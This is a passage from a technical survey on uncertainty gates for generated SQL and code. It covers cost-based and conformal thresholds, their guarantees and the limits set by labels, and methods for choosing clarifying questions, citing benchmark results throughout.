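Screening only the questions scores highest when the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 3.4 points. Requiring five matching samples is best from there to 5.3, and screening both questions and queries is best up to about 14. Above that, refusing every question scores highest. *TrustSQL* also includes a penalty equal to the number of questions, so a single error outweighs all the right answers. Under that penalty, only one of the 14 systems on the main leaderboard scored above zero on any dataset, and it had answered just one Spider question.

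### How the threshold moves with the penalty

Song and colleagues applied this scoring to their clinical agents, whose calibrated probabilities come from a classifier that reads each run. They set the threshold by formula for each penalty instead of tuning it. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, on a scale where 1 is perfect and refusing everything earns 0.03:

| Penalty | Delivers if chance of error is at most | Coverage | Delivered answers that were right | Score without gate | Score with gate |
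|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 38% | 73% | −0.02 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 20% | 17% | 86% | −1.34 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 10% | 3% | 95% | −3.53 | 0.04 |

Without the gate, the agent answered 84% of questions and got 48% of those right. GPT-4o without the gate did somewhat better, scoring 0.08, −1.08 and −3.02 at the three penalties. With the gate, it scored 0.24 at the lowest penalty and about the same as refusing everything at the other two. The estimated chance that its answer was right exceeded 90% on only three of the 2,101 test questions, so at a penalty of 9 the gate let almost no answers through.

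A stronger generator changes the score more than a better threshold can. On answerable questions, a system without a gate scores above zero as long as the penalty for a wrong answer is less than its ratio of right answers to wrong ones. That ratio is about 1.2 for a system that is right 54% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time. The gate still matters for the more accurate system, but mostly when the penalty is very high.

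A stricter gate also has to reject some right answers. Lee, Chay and Choi (2025), in *SCARE*, a successor to *TrustSQL*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash check 4,200 questions about hospital records together with queries from seven other systems. One of the wrong queries makes the manager's mistake, counting admissions instead of patients. Gemini either classified the question first or judged question and query together:

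| | Classify first | Judge together |
|---|---|---|
| Right queries kept right | 80.4% | 97.9% |
| Wrong queries corrected | 42.5% | 49.6% |
| Unanswerable questions caught | 93.0% | 70.7% |
| Ambiguous questions caught | 36.4% | 31.6% |

A quarter of the test questions were unanswerable, which favours the stricter method of classifying first. Suppose instead that 30 of 1,000 requests are unanswerable and 800 have a correct query. Classifying first would catch about seven more of the unanswerable requests but lose 140 more correct queries. Counting only those two groups, it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does about 20 times as much harm as losing a correct one.

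Extra protection is more important for smaller models. In *M3* (2025), a system built on the open model gpt-oss-20B refused only 69 of 100 unanswerable questions about hospital records.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested an alternative to setting a threshold, which is to tell the model the penalty for a mistake and let it decide when to answer. Across a range of penalties, the models kept giving wrong answers, even when the penalty far outweighed the reward. Their stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose, so the information needed to decide when to answer was still available, but the models didn't use it.

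*When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) tested four language-model systems as code reviewers. Three of them followed the stated decision rule on 88% to 98% of calls but still had high losses, because mentioning a high cost in the prompt made their probabilities less accurate. Losses fell for all four when they gave their probabilities under a prompt with equal costs and ordinary code then applied the high-cost threshold.

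A team should therefore keep the costs out of the prompt and apply the threshold in its own code, where it can also change the threshold without affecting the probabilities. But with the high-cost threshold, the reviewers approved at most 2.25% of the code changes, so people would still have had to check nearly all of them.

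## Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

A threshold calculated from costs is reliable only if the probabilities used to calculate it are accurate. Conformal risk control instead chooses the threshold directly from labelled outputs, and it guarantees a limit on the average error rate even when the detector's scores are badly calibrated. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Conformal Risk Control* and tested it mainly on images. Researchers have since used it to set thresholds for generated SQL.

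### How conformal risk control picks a threshold

For a gate, the procedure has five steps:

1. Collect n requests with labelled outputs. This is the calibration set, and the detector must not have trained on it.
2. Define the loss. It is 1 if the gate delivers a wrong output and 0 otherwise, so a withheld output costs nothing.
3. List the candidate thresholds and count the misses at each one.
4. Calculate a corrected average for each threshold, (misses + 1) / (n + 1).
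5. Choose the most permissive threshold whose corrected average is no higher than the target. If there is none, withhold everything.

Suppose a team has 40 labelled queries, uses agreement among five samples as the score, and sets a target of 10%:

| Deliver if agreement is at least | Delivered | Wrong among them | Plain average | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15 | 1 | 2.5% | 4.9% |
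| 0.8 | 25 | 3 | 7.5% | 9.8% |
| 0.6 | 30 | 4 | 10.0% | 12.2% |
| 0.4 | 36 | 7 | 17.5% | 19.5% |
| 0.2 | 40 | 10 | 25.0% | 26.8% |

The procedure picks a threshold of 0.8. The plain average would have allowed 0.6, but the correction adds the next request, whose label is still unknown, and counts it as a miss.

To prove this, suppose someone knows the labels of all 41 requests and picks the most permissive threshold at which at most 10% of them are misses. That choice doesn't depend on which request is new, so if each of the 41 is equally likely to be the new one, the new request has at most a 10% chance of being a miss at that threshold. The team's threshold is never more permissive than this one, because the team assumed the worst about the new request. A stricter threshold never adds a miss, so the 10% limit holds for the team's threshold too.

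The guarantee holds even with a poor detector, but the gate then withholds more queries. With n labelled queries in the calibration set, the corrected average is 1/(n + 1) even if there are no misses, so a 10% target needs at least nine queries and a 1% target needs at least 99. If the score has no ties, the expected risk is at most 2/(n + 1) below the target, which is 4.9 percentage points for 40 queries and 0.2 for 1,000.

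### What the guarantee covers

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the 10% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new requests. A team has only one calibration set, and the resulting threshold may by chance be too permissive. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied a 10% target to images of gut polyps, using 1,000 calibration images and 1,000 random splits. The risk averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so it exceeded 10% in many splits. With 40 calibration queries and a score without ties, the standard deviation would be about 4.6 points.

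The guarantee, like calibration, is an average over easy and hard questions, so a gate can meet its target error rate overall and still let through far more errors on the hard ones.

The guarantee requires new requests to resemble the calibration set. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) tested thresholds calibrated on one dataset on another, for tasks such as extracting names and answering factual questions. The generator's error rate was above the target in all 16 transfers, and the error rate of the delivered outputs was above it in 14. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) states that the trained model also has to stay fixed, so a team that retrains its detector needs to calibrate again.

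The guarantee limits marginal risk, the share of all requests for which a wrong query is delivered. Selective risk, the share of delivered queries that are wrong, can be higher. In the example it is 12%, because three of the 25 delivered queries are wrong. With a 10% target, up to 20% of delivered queries can be wrong if the gate delivers a query for half of all requests, and up to 50% if it delivers one for a fifth of them.

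The same procedure can't simply target selective risk, because a stricter gate can make selective risk worse. Suppose a gate delivers 30 outputs, of which four are wrong. If a higher threshold withholds five of the correct ones, selective risk rises from 13% to 16%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when a stricter setting can raise the loss, the procedure may miss its target by a wide margin. Two later papers recover a guarantee under extra conditions. The guarantee in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) requires a calibration set that is large relative to the number of candidate thresholds, and the one in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) requires the chosen threshold to remain stable when one example changes.

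Another option is to test selective risk directly and add a safety margin. In the simplest version that Kotte uses, the margin is √(ln(2/δ) / 2n), where n is the number of delivered calibration outputs and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With δ at 10% and 25 delivered outputs, the margin is 24 percentage points, so this method can't guarantee an error rate below 24%. If 5% of the delivered outputs are wrong, guaranteeing an error rate of at most 10% takes about 600 delivered calibration outputs. The need for so many labels may help explain why the selective-risk certificate in Richardson's study held only at the loosest target.

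### The least a gate has to withhold

If a generator is wrong too often, no method can reach a low selective risk without withholding a lot. Let m be the generator's error rate, a the target selective risk and c the coverage. Delivered errors can make up at most a × c of all requests. Withheld errors can make up at most 1 − c, which happens if every withheld output is wrong. Together they must account for all the errors:

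m ≤ a × c + (1 − c)

Rearranging gives the smallest possible share of withheld outputs:

1 − c ≥ (m − a) / (1 − a)

If a generator is wrong 25% of the time and the target is 10%, the minimum share of outputs to withhold is 0.15/0.90, or 16.7%. Out of 1,000 outputs, a perfect detector would withhold 167, all of them wrong, and leave 83 errors among the other 833. If the 10% target is for marginal risk instead, the minimum is m − a, or 15%.

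Real detectors withhold more, because they also stop right outputs. Richardson's generator was wrong on 55% of questions, so a selective risk of 20% requires withholding at least 44%. His best combination of signals withheld 91%. When outputs are simply right or wrong, Kotte shows that the gap between this minimum and the best possible gate depends only on how well the score ranks them. (A small calibration set widens the gap further.)

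A team can therefore estimate the error rate on a labelled sample and calculate the minimum before building anything. If that minimum exceeds what users would accept, the team needs a better generator or a looser target. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and strict target, and his most efficient method found a usable threshold for only 80 of them.

### Guarantees for choosing tables and columns

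A guarantee can also apply to one step of building a query. *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025; not the group that built the CodeBERT detector) applies one to schema linking, the step in which a model lists the tables and columns that a question needs. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write this list. Its token probabilities were close to 1 whether the list was right or wrong, so they could not be used to detect mistakes.

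The researchers instead looked for branching points, the tokens at which the model's list departs from the correct one:

1. The model writes a list for a training question. At the first wrong token, the researchers record a branching point, put in the correct token and let the model continue. More than 90% of wrong lists had only one or two branching points.
2. For each layer of the model, a small classifier learns to recognise branching points from the layer's hidden states.
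3. Conformal prediction, the older method that conformal risk control extends, turns each classifier's output into a set containing "branching point", "not a branching point" or both. On average, the set includes the truth for at least 1 − α of tokens.
4. The five best classifiers vote. If "branching point" survives the vote, the system withholds the answer or asks a person about the table or column.

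On average, at most a share α of the five sets leave out the truth. A majority vote can leave it out only if at least half of the sets do, which has a probability of at most 2α. With α at 0.1, the majority vote is guaranteed to include the truth with a probability of at least 80%.

However, the calibration uses all tokens, and very few tokens are branching points. A detector that never raised an alarm could be correct on 80% of tokens, so the proof doesn't show that the system finds 80% of the branching points. The system found more than 80% of them in the experiments, but that result could change on other data.

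These are the results for choosing tables on BIRD:

| When the system stops | Questions answered | Right among those answered | Stopped needlessly, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 79.7% | 0% |
| At every alarm | 68.1% | 98.9% | 12.8% |
| Unless a second model overrules the alarm | 86.9% | 90.8% | 2.2% |

With an error rate of 20.3%, the system had to withhold at least 19.4% of its answers to reach a selective risk of 1.1%. It withheld 31.9%, and in nearly all of the additional cases it stopped needlessly. For columns, the system answered 64.5% of the questions, and 97.4% of the lists it gave were right.

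When a simulated person who always knew the right answer resolved every alarm, the system had the right tables for 96.9% of questions and the right columns for 96.0%. It needed help on about a third of the questions. The same 7-billion-parameter model then wrote correct SQL for 64.7% of questions, compared with 55.8% for the best earlier method with that model and 66.2% with a perfect list of tables and columns. The guarantee covers only the choice of tables and columns, so a query can still have a missing DISTINCT or a wrong filter.

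Chen and colleagues also tested the system with real people, ten students with SQL experience and ten without. The students judged whether a table or column was relevant to a question. The system chose the right tables for 96.2% of questions with the beginners' answers and 98.3% with the experienced students' answers. Like the students who tested MISP, these students were interpreting somebody else's request.

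### Programs with the uncertain parts removed

For code, a system can deliver the parts of a program that it trusts and leave the rest blank. In the Python version of the sales manager's query, it might deliver this:

```
ids = [o.customer_id for o in orders if o.year == 2023]
return len(...)
```

The result is a partial program, which stands for every complete program you can get by filling the gap. One of these uses `set(ids)` and returns the correct 1,340, so the partial program contains a correct solution even though the original program was wrong.

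Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation*, built such a system, called RisCoSet. It treats a program as a syntax tree, in which each expression is a node above the smaller expressions it contains:

1. The system gives every node an uncertainty, the negative logarithm of its probability given the nodes above it.
2. It keeps as many nodes as it can without letting their total uncertainty exceed a limit λ. If it removes a node, it also removes everything below that node. By default it can remove only one branch of the tree.
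3. For each calibration task, the generator writes 20 more programs, and tests show which of them are correct. The partial program fails if no known correct program fits it.
4. A statistical test at each value of λ checks whether the failure rate is below the target. The system uses the largest λ that passes, because that keeps the most code.

The guarantee is stronger than an average. With 90% confidence in the calibration set, the failure rate on similar tasks stays below the target. But deleting the whole program would also satisfy it, since any correct program fits an empty one. The useful measure is therefore how much code has to go. These are results on MBPP, the set of short Python tasks:

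| Guaranteed share with a correct completion | Observed share | Code removed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92.1% | 82.3% |
| 85.5% | 88.5% | 71.8% |
| 81% | 82.9% | 50.6% |
| 72% | 74.1% | 27.8% |
| 63% | 66.5% | 3.4% |

(The last four rows use 80 extra programs per task and accept some of them as correct without running tests, which weakens the guarantee.)

At a 10% risk target, less than a fifth of the syntax tree remains, so the programmer has to write most of the program. Keeping about half the tree means accepting that nearly one partial program in five can't be completed into any known correct solution. Xu and colleagues still removed up to 24.5% less code than the best earlier method. Their three generators were open models from 2024, and a stronger generator should need fewer removals. The partial program doesn't show how to write the removed code.

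### A 10% guarantee under expert labels

All of these guarantees limit the share of outputs that would be labelled wrong, so the limit is only as reliable as the labels. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues measured how much this matters for four open models specialised in SQL, on 508 reworded Spider questions. Each model wrote 50 queries per question. The system answered with a query from the largest group whose results matched and used agreement as its score.

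Conformal risk control then set a threshold for a 10% marginal risk on half of the questions, using labels from the single database that comes with the benchmark. The researchers measured the risk on the other half and averaged over 200 random splits. They also repeated the procedure with a test suite, which requires matching results on several databases, for both the grouping and the labels:

| Model | Single-database threshold, single-database labels | Single-database threshold, test-suite labels | Test-suite threshold, test-suite labels |
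|---|---|---|---|
| Kwai-32B | 9.8% | 20.0% | 9.7% |
| Kwai-14B | 10.0% | 18.1% | 9.8% |
| Omni-32B | 9.5% | 19.0% | 9.4% |
| XiYan-32B | 9.8% | 13.0% | 10.1% |

Each risk was close to 10%, as intended, when measured with the labels used to set the threshold. The other labels gave a risk up to twice as high. The test-suite threshold brought the risk back down, mainly because the models answered fewer questions. The share answered fell by 14 to 17 percentage points for the first three models and by five for XiYan-32B. Five other scores, including two based on token probabilities, understated the risk in the same way.

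The two SQL experts, who judged the answers of two models without seeing either set of labels, gave a third result for the single-database threshold:

| Model | Single-database labels | Test-suite labels | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XiYan-32B | 9.9% | 13.0% | 20.0% |
| Kwai-32B | 9.8% | 20.3% | 17.2% |

The gate withheld almost none of XiYan-32B's answers, because the labels from the single database marked only about 11% of them wrong, already close to the 10% target. The experts judged about 20% of the answers wrong, and nearly all of those reached the user.

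Setting the threshold with the test suite's stricter labels lowered the risk, but not to the 10% target. Based on the experts' labels, the risk was still about 17.6% for XiYan-32B and 12.6% for Kwai-32B. The test suite had also underestimated the risk of the original XiYan-32B gate and overestimated that of the original Kwai-32B gate, so a team can't rely on its labels to give an upper limit on the risk.

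The expert figures come from one set of samples for two models on one benchmark, and they depend somewhat on how the researchers counted ambiguous questions. But under every counting method the researchers tried, the experts put the risk 6 to 12 percentage points higher than the single-database labels did.

### Using the guarantee in practice

Liu and colleagues recommend that teams reporting a guaranteed risk name the labels that set the threshold and the labels that tested it. A difference between the two sets of labels is evidence of real errors only after somebody has checked the questions and reference queries. That check can start with faults that are easy to find by running the reference queries, such as an empty result, a join without a condition, or a sort on numbers stored as text. One reference query sorts fuel economy as text and names a Citroën as the most economical car, but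 sorting the values as numbers gives a Mazda.

They also advise against testing an agreement score on the same databases used to group its samples. Every agreement score in the study looked better when the labels came from the databases used to form its groups. With test-suite labels, grouping by the suite raised AUROC by eight to nine points for the two models that the experts examined. With expert labels, the gain was 7.0 points for Kwai-32B and 1.5 for XiYan-32B, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

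The guarantee remains useful when the labels come from people who know the data. The method works with any score, protects on average against a threshold that only looked safe because the sample was small, and withholds every output if no threshold meets the target. In the same study, thresholds set on nine databases also worked on ten others, with average risks of 8.9% to 11.0% under the single-database labels. The method doesn't guarantee this for unfamiliar databases, as Kotte's failed transfers show, so a team should label a new sample when the database, the generator or the mix of questions changes.

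At five minutes per query, labelling 200 of a team's own queries would take about 17 hours. For a 10% target and a score without ties, the resulting risk would vary between such samples with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. The benchmark's labels introduced a much larger error for XiYan-32B and Kwai-32B.

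## Choosing what to ask the user

When a gate stops an output, the system has to decide whom to involve. Asking the user helps if the request was ambiguous or incomplete. If the request was clear and the generator made a mistake, the user may have no more information about the mistake than the system has.

### Ambiguous requests and generator mistakes

*Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (Ziletti and D'Ambrosi, 2026) gives the example of a medical researcher who asks how many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis. "Over 18" could mean the patient's age now or at diagnosis, and each reading needs a different query. The database can't show which one the researcher meant, but asking the researcher one question settles it.

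The request for women who opened accounts at the Jesenik branch was clear, but the generator matched client numbers with account numbers. If the system asked whether those numbers should match, a branch manager who had never seen the tables might well say yes. An analyst, or a rule that checks joins against the schema, would find the mistake.

Both problems can make sampled queries disagree, so a single uncertainty score can't tell them apart. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out that this also makes such scores worse at predicting errors, because a model can look uncertain just because the question has several good answers. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi therefore calculate two scores. A model first writes out several readings of the request, and the generator then writes several queries for each reading. One score measures how much the readings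 differ, and the other measures how much the results still vary once the reading is fixed. Together they suggest what to do:

| | Results agree within each reading | Results vary within a reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings are nearly the same | deliver | send to review |
| Readings differ | ask the user | ask the user, then review |

The queries that scored high on both made up 25% of the total and contained 51% of the errors. Like agreement, the method can't catch a mistake that the generator makes every time.

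### Expected benefit of a question

Suppose the sales manager asks for the top customer of 2023, and the system has three candidate queries:

| Query | Probability | Meaning of "top" | Source of the year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | most money spent | `year` column | customer 17 |
| B | 40% | most money spent | order date | customer 17 |
| C | 20% | most orders | `year` column | customer 23 |

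Without asking, the system would deliver customer 17 and be wrong 20% of the time. It could ask whether "top" means the most money or the most orders, or it could ask whether to take the year from the `year` column or the order date. If a question costs C and a miss costs M, the expected benefit of asking is

M × (chance of error now − average chance of error after the answer) − C

Asking the user what "top" means removes the whole 20% risk. If a question takes two minutes and a miss loses 60, as before, asking saves an average of 12 minutes, or ten after subtracting the time for the question.

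Asking about the source of the year has no such benefit. There is a 40% chance that the manager chooses the order date, in which case B is right. If the manager chooses the `year` column, A and C remain, at odds of two to one, and the system still delivers customer 17 and is wrong a third of the time. The average risk is 0.6 × 1/3 = 20%, the same as before, so the question wastes two minutes. A question is worth asking only if at least one possible answer would change what the system delivers.

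Systems often choose questions by expected information gain instead, which is the average drop in entropy across the candidates. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to SQL. In the manager's case, the rule wrongly favors asking about the source of the year, with a gain of 0.67, over the meaning of "top", with a gain of 0.50, because the source splits the candidates more evenly. The paper's own example, a request to list sales employees who joined after 2020, shows the same weakness. By the paper's formula, asking whether to show all columns or only names and numbers gains 0.97 bits, while asking whether to include the marketing department gains 0.72, even though only the marketing question affects who is on the list. Grouping candidates by result before calculating the gain helps, and in the manager's case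 it lowers the gain for the source of the year to 0.12.

The idea of asking only when the answer is worth the trouble of asking comes from decision theory, and *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces it to work from the 1950s and 1960s. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to language models in four tasks, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, where it did at least as well as hand-tuned thresholds.

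*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) also takes into account that users can correct a result afterwards. The system lists what the user might want, simulates the answers to a question, and asks it only if asking looks better than acting immediately. In planning household tasks for a simulated user, it satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask, and asked about a fifth as many questions. When corrections took little effort, the system often calculated that asking first had no benefit. Corrections are less dependable when errors are silent, though, because a manager who sees a plausible number has no reason to correct it.

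### Asking the user to confirm a paraphrase

A system can also help users notice a mistake by telling them what the program will do. *Did You Mean...?* (Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme, 2023) tested this on requests to a digital assistant. If the generator's confidence was low, a second model turned the program back into an ordinary sentence, which the user accepted or rejected. The user makes one decision about the whole program, rather than answering yes-or-no questions about single steps as in MISP.

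The researchers chose 100 programs with confidence below 0.6, of which 67 were wrong. Three crowd workers judged each paraphrase, and the majority decided:

| Policy | Wrong programs run | Right programs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Run everything | 67 | 0 |
| Stop below a confidence of 0.40 | 16 | 17 |
| Run what people accept | 37 | 2 |

People rejected hardly any correct programs, but they accepted more than half of the wrong ones. When the generator wrote a new program from the accepted paraphrase, the number of wrong programs run fell to 28.

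A paraphrase can leave out the detail that is wrong. "The number of customers with orders in 2023" would describe the sales manager's query equally well with or without DISTINCT. This problem also arises when people choose from a list. Given up to ten paraphrases for each of another 100 requests, people corrected five wrong programs and replaced four right ones with wrong ones, often because two different programs had nearly identical descriptions.

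### Questions from programs that disagree

*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses the behaviour of sampled programs to decide both when to ask the user and what to ask. It groups the programs by their outputs on shared inputs, as the detectors that measure agreement do. If all the outputs match, it delivers one of the programs. Otherwise, a model compares one program from each group, identifies what the request left unspecified and writes questions about it.

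The system flagged 140 of 427 short Python tasks and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each flagged task. With answers from ten people, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. That is about 42 more correct programs for 399 questions, or between nine and ten questions per additional correct program. But the people saw the tasks' test cases, including the expected outputs, so they could look up what a program should do. Accuracy was almost as high, at 78.7%, when a simulated user with the same tests answered the questions. Neither result measures how well people would answer if they had only their own idea of what they wanted.

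Sampled programs may also disagree because one has a bug, and then asking the user about the difference wastes their time. If every program makes the same unstated assumption, the system doesn't ask about it. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) lists the open points in a request and asks the model for two programs that differ on one of them, so it doesn't depend on samples differing by chance.

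### Testing whether an answer would change the program

To measure missed and needless questions separately, researchers need to know what a request leaves out. For *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted one to three details from each of a set of complete programming problems. The resulting 419 tasks have 690 known gaps, each paired with a clarifying question and the deleted text as its answer. One task includes the phrase "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B.

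The same group then developed a method that tests a question before asking it, which Fang, Li and colleagues describe in *CONTRA* (2026):

1. A model lists possible questions over several rounds and writes two plausible answers to each.
2. It drops questions that don't concern the program's behaviour or that the request already answers.
3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other, and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs.
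4. It keeps the question if, on at least one input, two of the three programs in each group agree on an output and the two groups' outputs differ.
5. It asks the most useful question left, reads the answer and decides whether to continue, up to a limit of five.

For the problem above, A = 2 and B = 3 gives 25 under one reading and 7 under the other, so the question passes. Requiring two matching programs in each group keeps a single bug from being mistaken for an ambiguity.

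The first two results columns are averages over GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question counts as needless if it matches none of the remaining known gaps, so the count includes some reasonable questions that the annotators hadn't thought of.

| Method | Necessary questions missed | Questions asked that were needless | Programs right, GPT-5.5 | Programs right, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
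|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides for itself | 81% | 58% | 62.5% | 56.1% |
| Second agent reviews the decision | 76% | 67% | 63.7% | 55.5% |
| ClarifyGPT | 72% | 83% | 64.0% | 53.4% |
| CONTRA | 62% | 55% | 64.6% | 57.3% |

CONTRA did best on both kinds of mistake but still missed most of the gaps. The execution test in steps 3 and 4 discards some necessary questions along with the needless ones. Without it, GPT-5-mini would have missed 61% of necessary questions instead of 65%, but 72% of its questions would have been needless instead of 64%.

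The better questions led to only one or two more correct programs per 100 tasks. In the earlier benchmark study, filling every gap recovered most of the accuracy lost to the deletions, so the missing details do matter. The gain was probably small partly because the models filled in some of the details correctly without the user's help.

On 80 complete tasks, where no questions were needed, CONTRA and the coding agent Claude Code, both using the open model Qwen3.8-27B, each asked something on 5%. Another agent, OpenHands, asked on 32.5%. A model answered the questions from the deleted text, so these tests don't show whether a real user would understand the questions or know the answers.

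The researchers also built a version for Claude Code that doesn't interrupt the work. It reviews the finished change and lists the decisions that the request left open, with what the agent did and what it could have done instead. On 40 tasks from real projects, it found 262 decisions, 116 of which were missing from the agent's own account of its work. The list makes it easier for developers to correct decisions they would otherwise miss.

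### Inspecting the request or comparing queries

A system that writes SQL can look for ambiguities by examining the user's request or by comparing sampled queries. *Two Surfaces of Ambiguity* (Liu and Erdelt, 2026), a workshop paper from the database conference VLDB, compares the two methods on 300 tasks from *BIRD-INTERACT* (2025), a benchmark in which a model plays the user. The tasks have 1,550 annotated ambiguities.

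For introspection, one call asks the model to list every ambiguity it can find in the request. For sampling, one call produces ten different queries, and another compares them and writes questions about the differences. The table gives the share of ambiguities found, as a range over three open models:

| What the request leaves open | Number | Introspection | Sampling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
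| Which table or column it refers to | 157 | 80–91% | 56–86% | 90–97% |
| How to join the tables | 69 | 20–38% | 40–86% | 48–89% |
| What to do with empty values | 108 | 17–23% | 28–38% | 38–41% |
| How to round | 115 | 5–10% | 4–15% | 9–19% |
| Whether to remove repeats (DISTINCT) | 20 | 10–15% | 10–22% | 13–25% |
| All ambiguities | 1,550 | 57–63% | 53–66% | 66–72% |

Introspection was better at finding vague words in the request, while sampling was better at finding choices that the model makes only when it writes the query, such as whether to keep rows with no match in another table. Neither method was likely to produce a question about DISTINCT, the choice that caused the sales manager's wrong count, but the benchmark has only 20 such cases.

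Together, the methods missed 28% to 34% of the ambiguities, and only 3% to 10% of their questions were unnecessary. That share is far lower than in the tests of CONTRA, but this benchmark accepts a question about any real ambiguity, even one that isn't on its list. The combined method produced 12 to 17 questions per task, or about ten after removing duplicates, which is more than most users would answer.

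Liu and Erdelt then gave the questions to agents that could afford about three of them. The share of tasks in which the agent got the first query right was:

| Model | No list of questions | From introspection | From both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 16% | 26% | 25% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 23% | 30% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28% | 31% | 32% |

The gain for Qwen could be due to chance. The extra ambiguities that sampling found hardly affected success, partly because the benchmark treats choices about joins and empty values as minor and partly because the agents could ask too few questions to cover them. Under that limit, asking the important questions first matters more than finding a few more. Questions about joins also need rewording before they reach a user. A manager may not know what a left join is but can say whether the list should include customers without orders.

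### Training a model to ask answerable questions

Users can't answer every relevant question. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this in *Asking What Matters*, using software issues with some information removed. A person who reports a bug can usually share the error message but is unlikely to know the order in which the program's internal components run.

The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to write questions, using four rewards. They rewarded questions that the issue didn't already answer, that were specific to the issue, that the full issue text could answer, and that asked for the kinds of information most closely linked to success. A separate coding agent then worked on 250 issues with the answers:

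| Questions from | Issues solved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Trained model | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Full issue text, no questions needed | 41.6% | 0 |

The trained model matched GPT-5 while asking two fewer questions per issue. It asked about error messages and other signs of failure in 26% of its questions, compared with 10% for GPT-5. About 63% of both models' questions were still unnecessary, because the user had no answer or had already provided the information. When the researchers left out the reward for answerable questions, the agent solved only 24.4% of the issues, barely more than when it asked none.

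GPT-5 simulated the user and answered from the full issue text, so "answerable" means that the text contained the answer. A real user might know more or less.

### Incomplete requests from clients

A request for a whole application can leave out much more. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from jobs worth at least $4,000 each on the freelance site Upwork. The agent gets an incomplete request and can question a simulated client with no limit. It then builds the software without further contact, and the task counts as solved only if every acceptance test passes.

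GPT-6 Astra did best of nine models and solved 67%. The researchers also tested two cheaper models with different amounts of information:

| Model | No questions allowed | After questioning the client | All requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking made far more difference here than on the short programming tasks, probably because an agent can't guess a client's business rules. But the agents stopped asking too soon. When they ended the conversation, the client had fully explained, on average, only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. (These averages leave out conversations of unusual length.) The agents also misunderstood some of what they heard, later giving wrong answers about 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had explained in full.

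Letting the agents ask questions while coding lowered Luna's score from 49% to 26% and Flash's from 39% to 13%. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents confused new answers with assumptions already built into the code. The agents' instructions may also have contributed, so this doesn't show that a developer should never ask a question halfway through. In the original conversations with real clients, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation.

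### What simulated users leave untested

*SWE-Clar* used GPT-5.6 Luna to simulate the client and gave it the complete requirements. A second copy of the model checked every reply before the agent saw it and returned 561 of 4,418 for revision. More than half of the returned replies were wrong. Real clients' replies are not checked this way, and real clients may also change their minds or stop replying.

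Simulated users can still be convincing. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four people compared coding sessions with real and simulated users and mistook the simulated one for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a session can look real even if the simulated user's answers are more complete than a real user's would be.

The people who tested paraphrases, ClarifyGPT and MISP answered questions about someone else's request, which can make the questions look less useful than they are. ClarifyGPT's participants could also look at the expected outputs, which has the opposite effect. A fairer test would use people with their own requests and let them check the final result against what they meant.

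## Review gates in production and how to audit them

A gate in production handles users' own requests, which have no reference queries or hidden tests. Companies that publish figures on their gates therefore either run them on benchmarks or count easily seen events, such as interruptions and changes that somebody later reversed. To estimate how many wrong outputs get through, a team has to check a sample of the delivered ones itself.

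### A confidence score for database answers

Venkat and Anjali audited the gate that their own company, Numberz.ai, built for answers from databases. Its designers chose the weights and cut-offs by judgement and had never measured how well they worked. The score is a weighted average of five parts:

| Part | Weight | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 30% | whether the tables exist, the joined columns share values, and no placeholder such as −1 appears as data |
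| Figures | 20% | whether the written answer cites numbers that the query returned |
| Safety | 20% | the lower of a checklist score and the entropy score for five samples |
| Retrieval | 20% | evidence from outside the database (not used in these tests) |
| Completeness | 10% | how many parts of the question the answer covers |

The gate shows answers that score at least 0.80, shows those scoring from 0.60 up to 0.80 with a warning, and withholds the rest. A serious fault, such as a missing table or an unsupported claim, caps an answer's score at 0.59, so the gate withholds the answer even if the rest of it is good.

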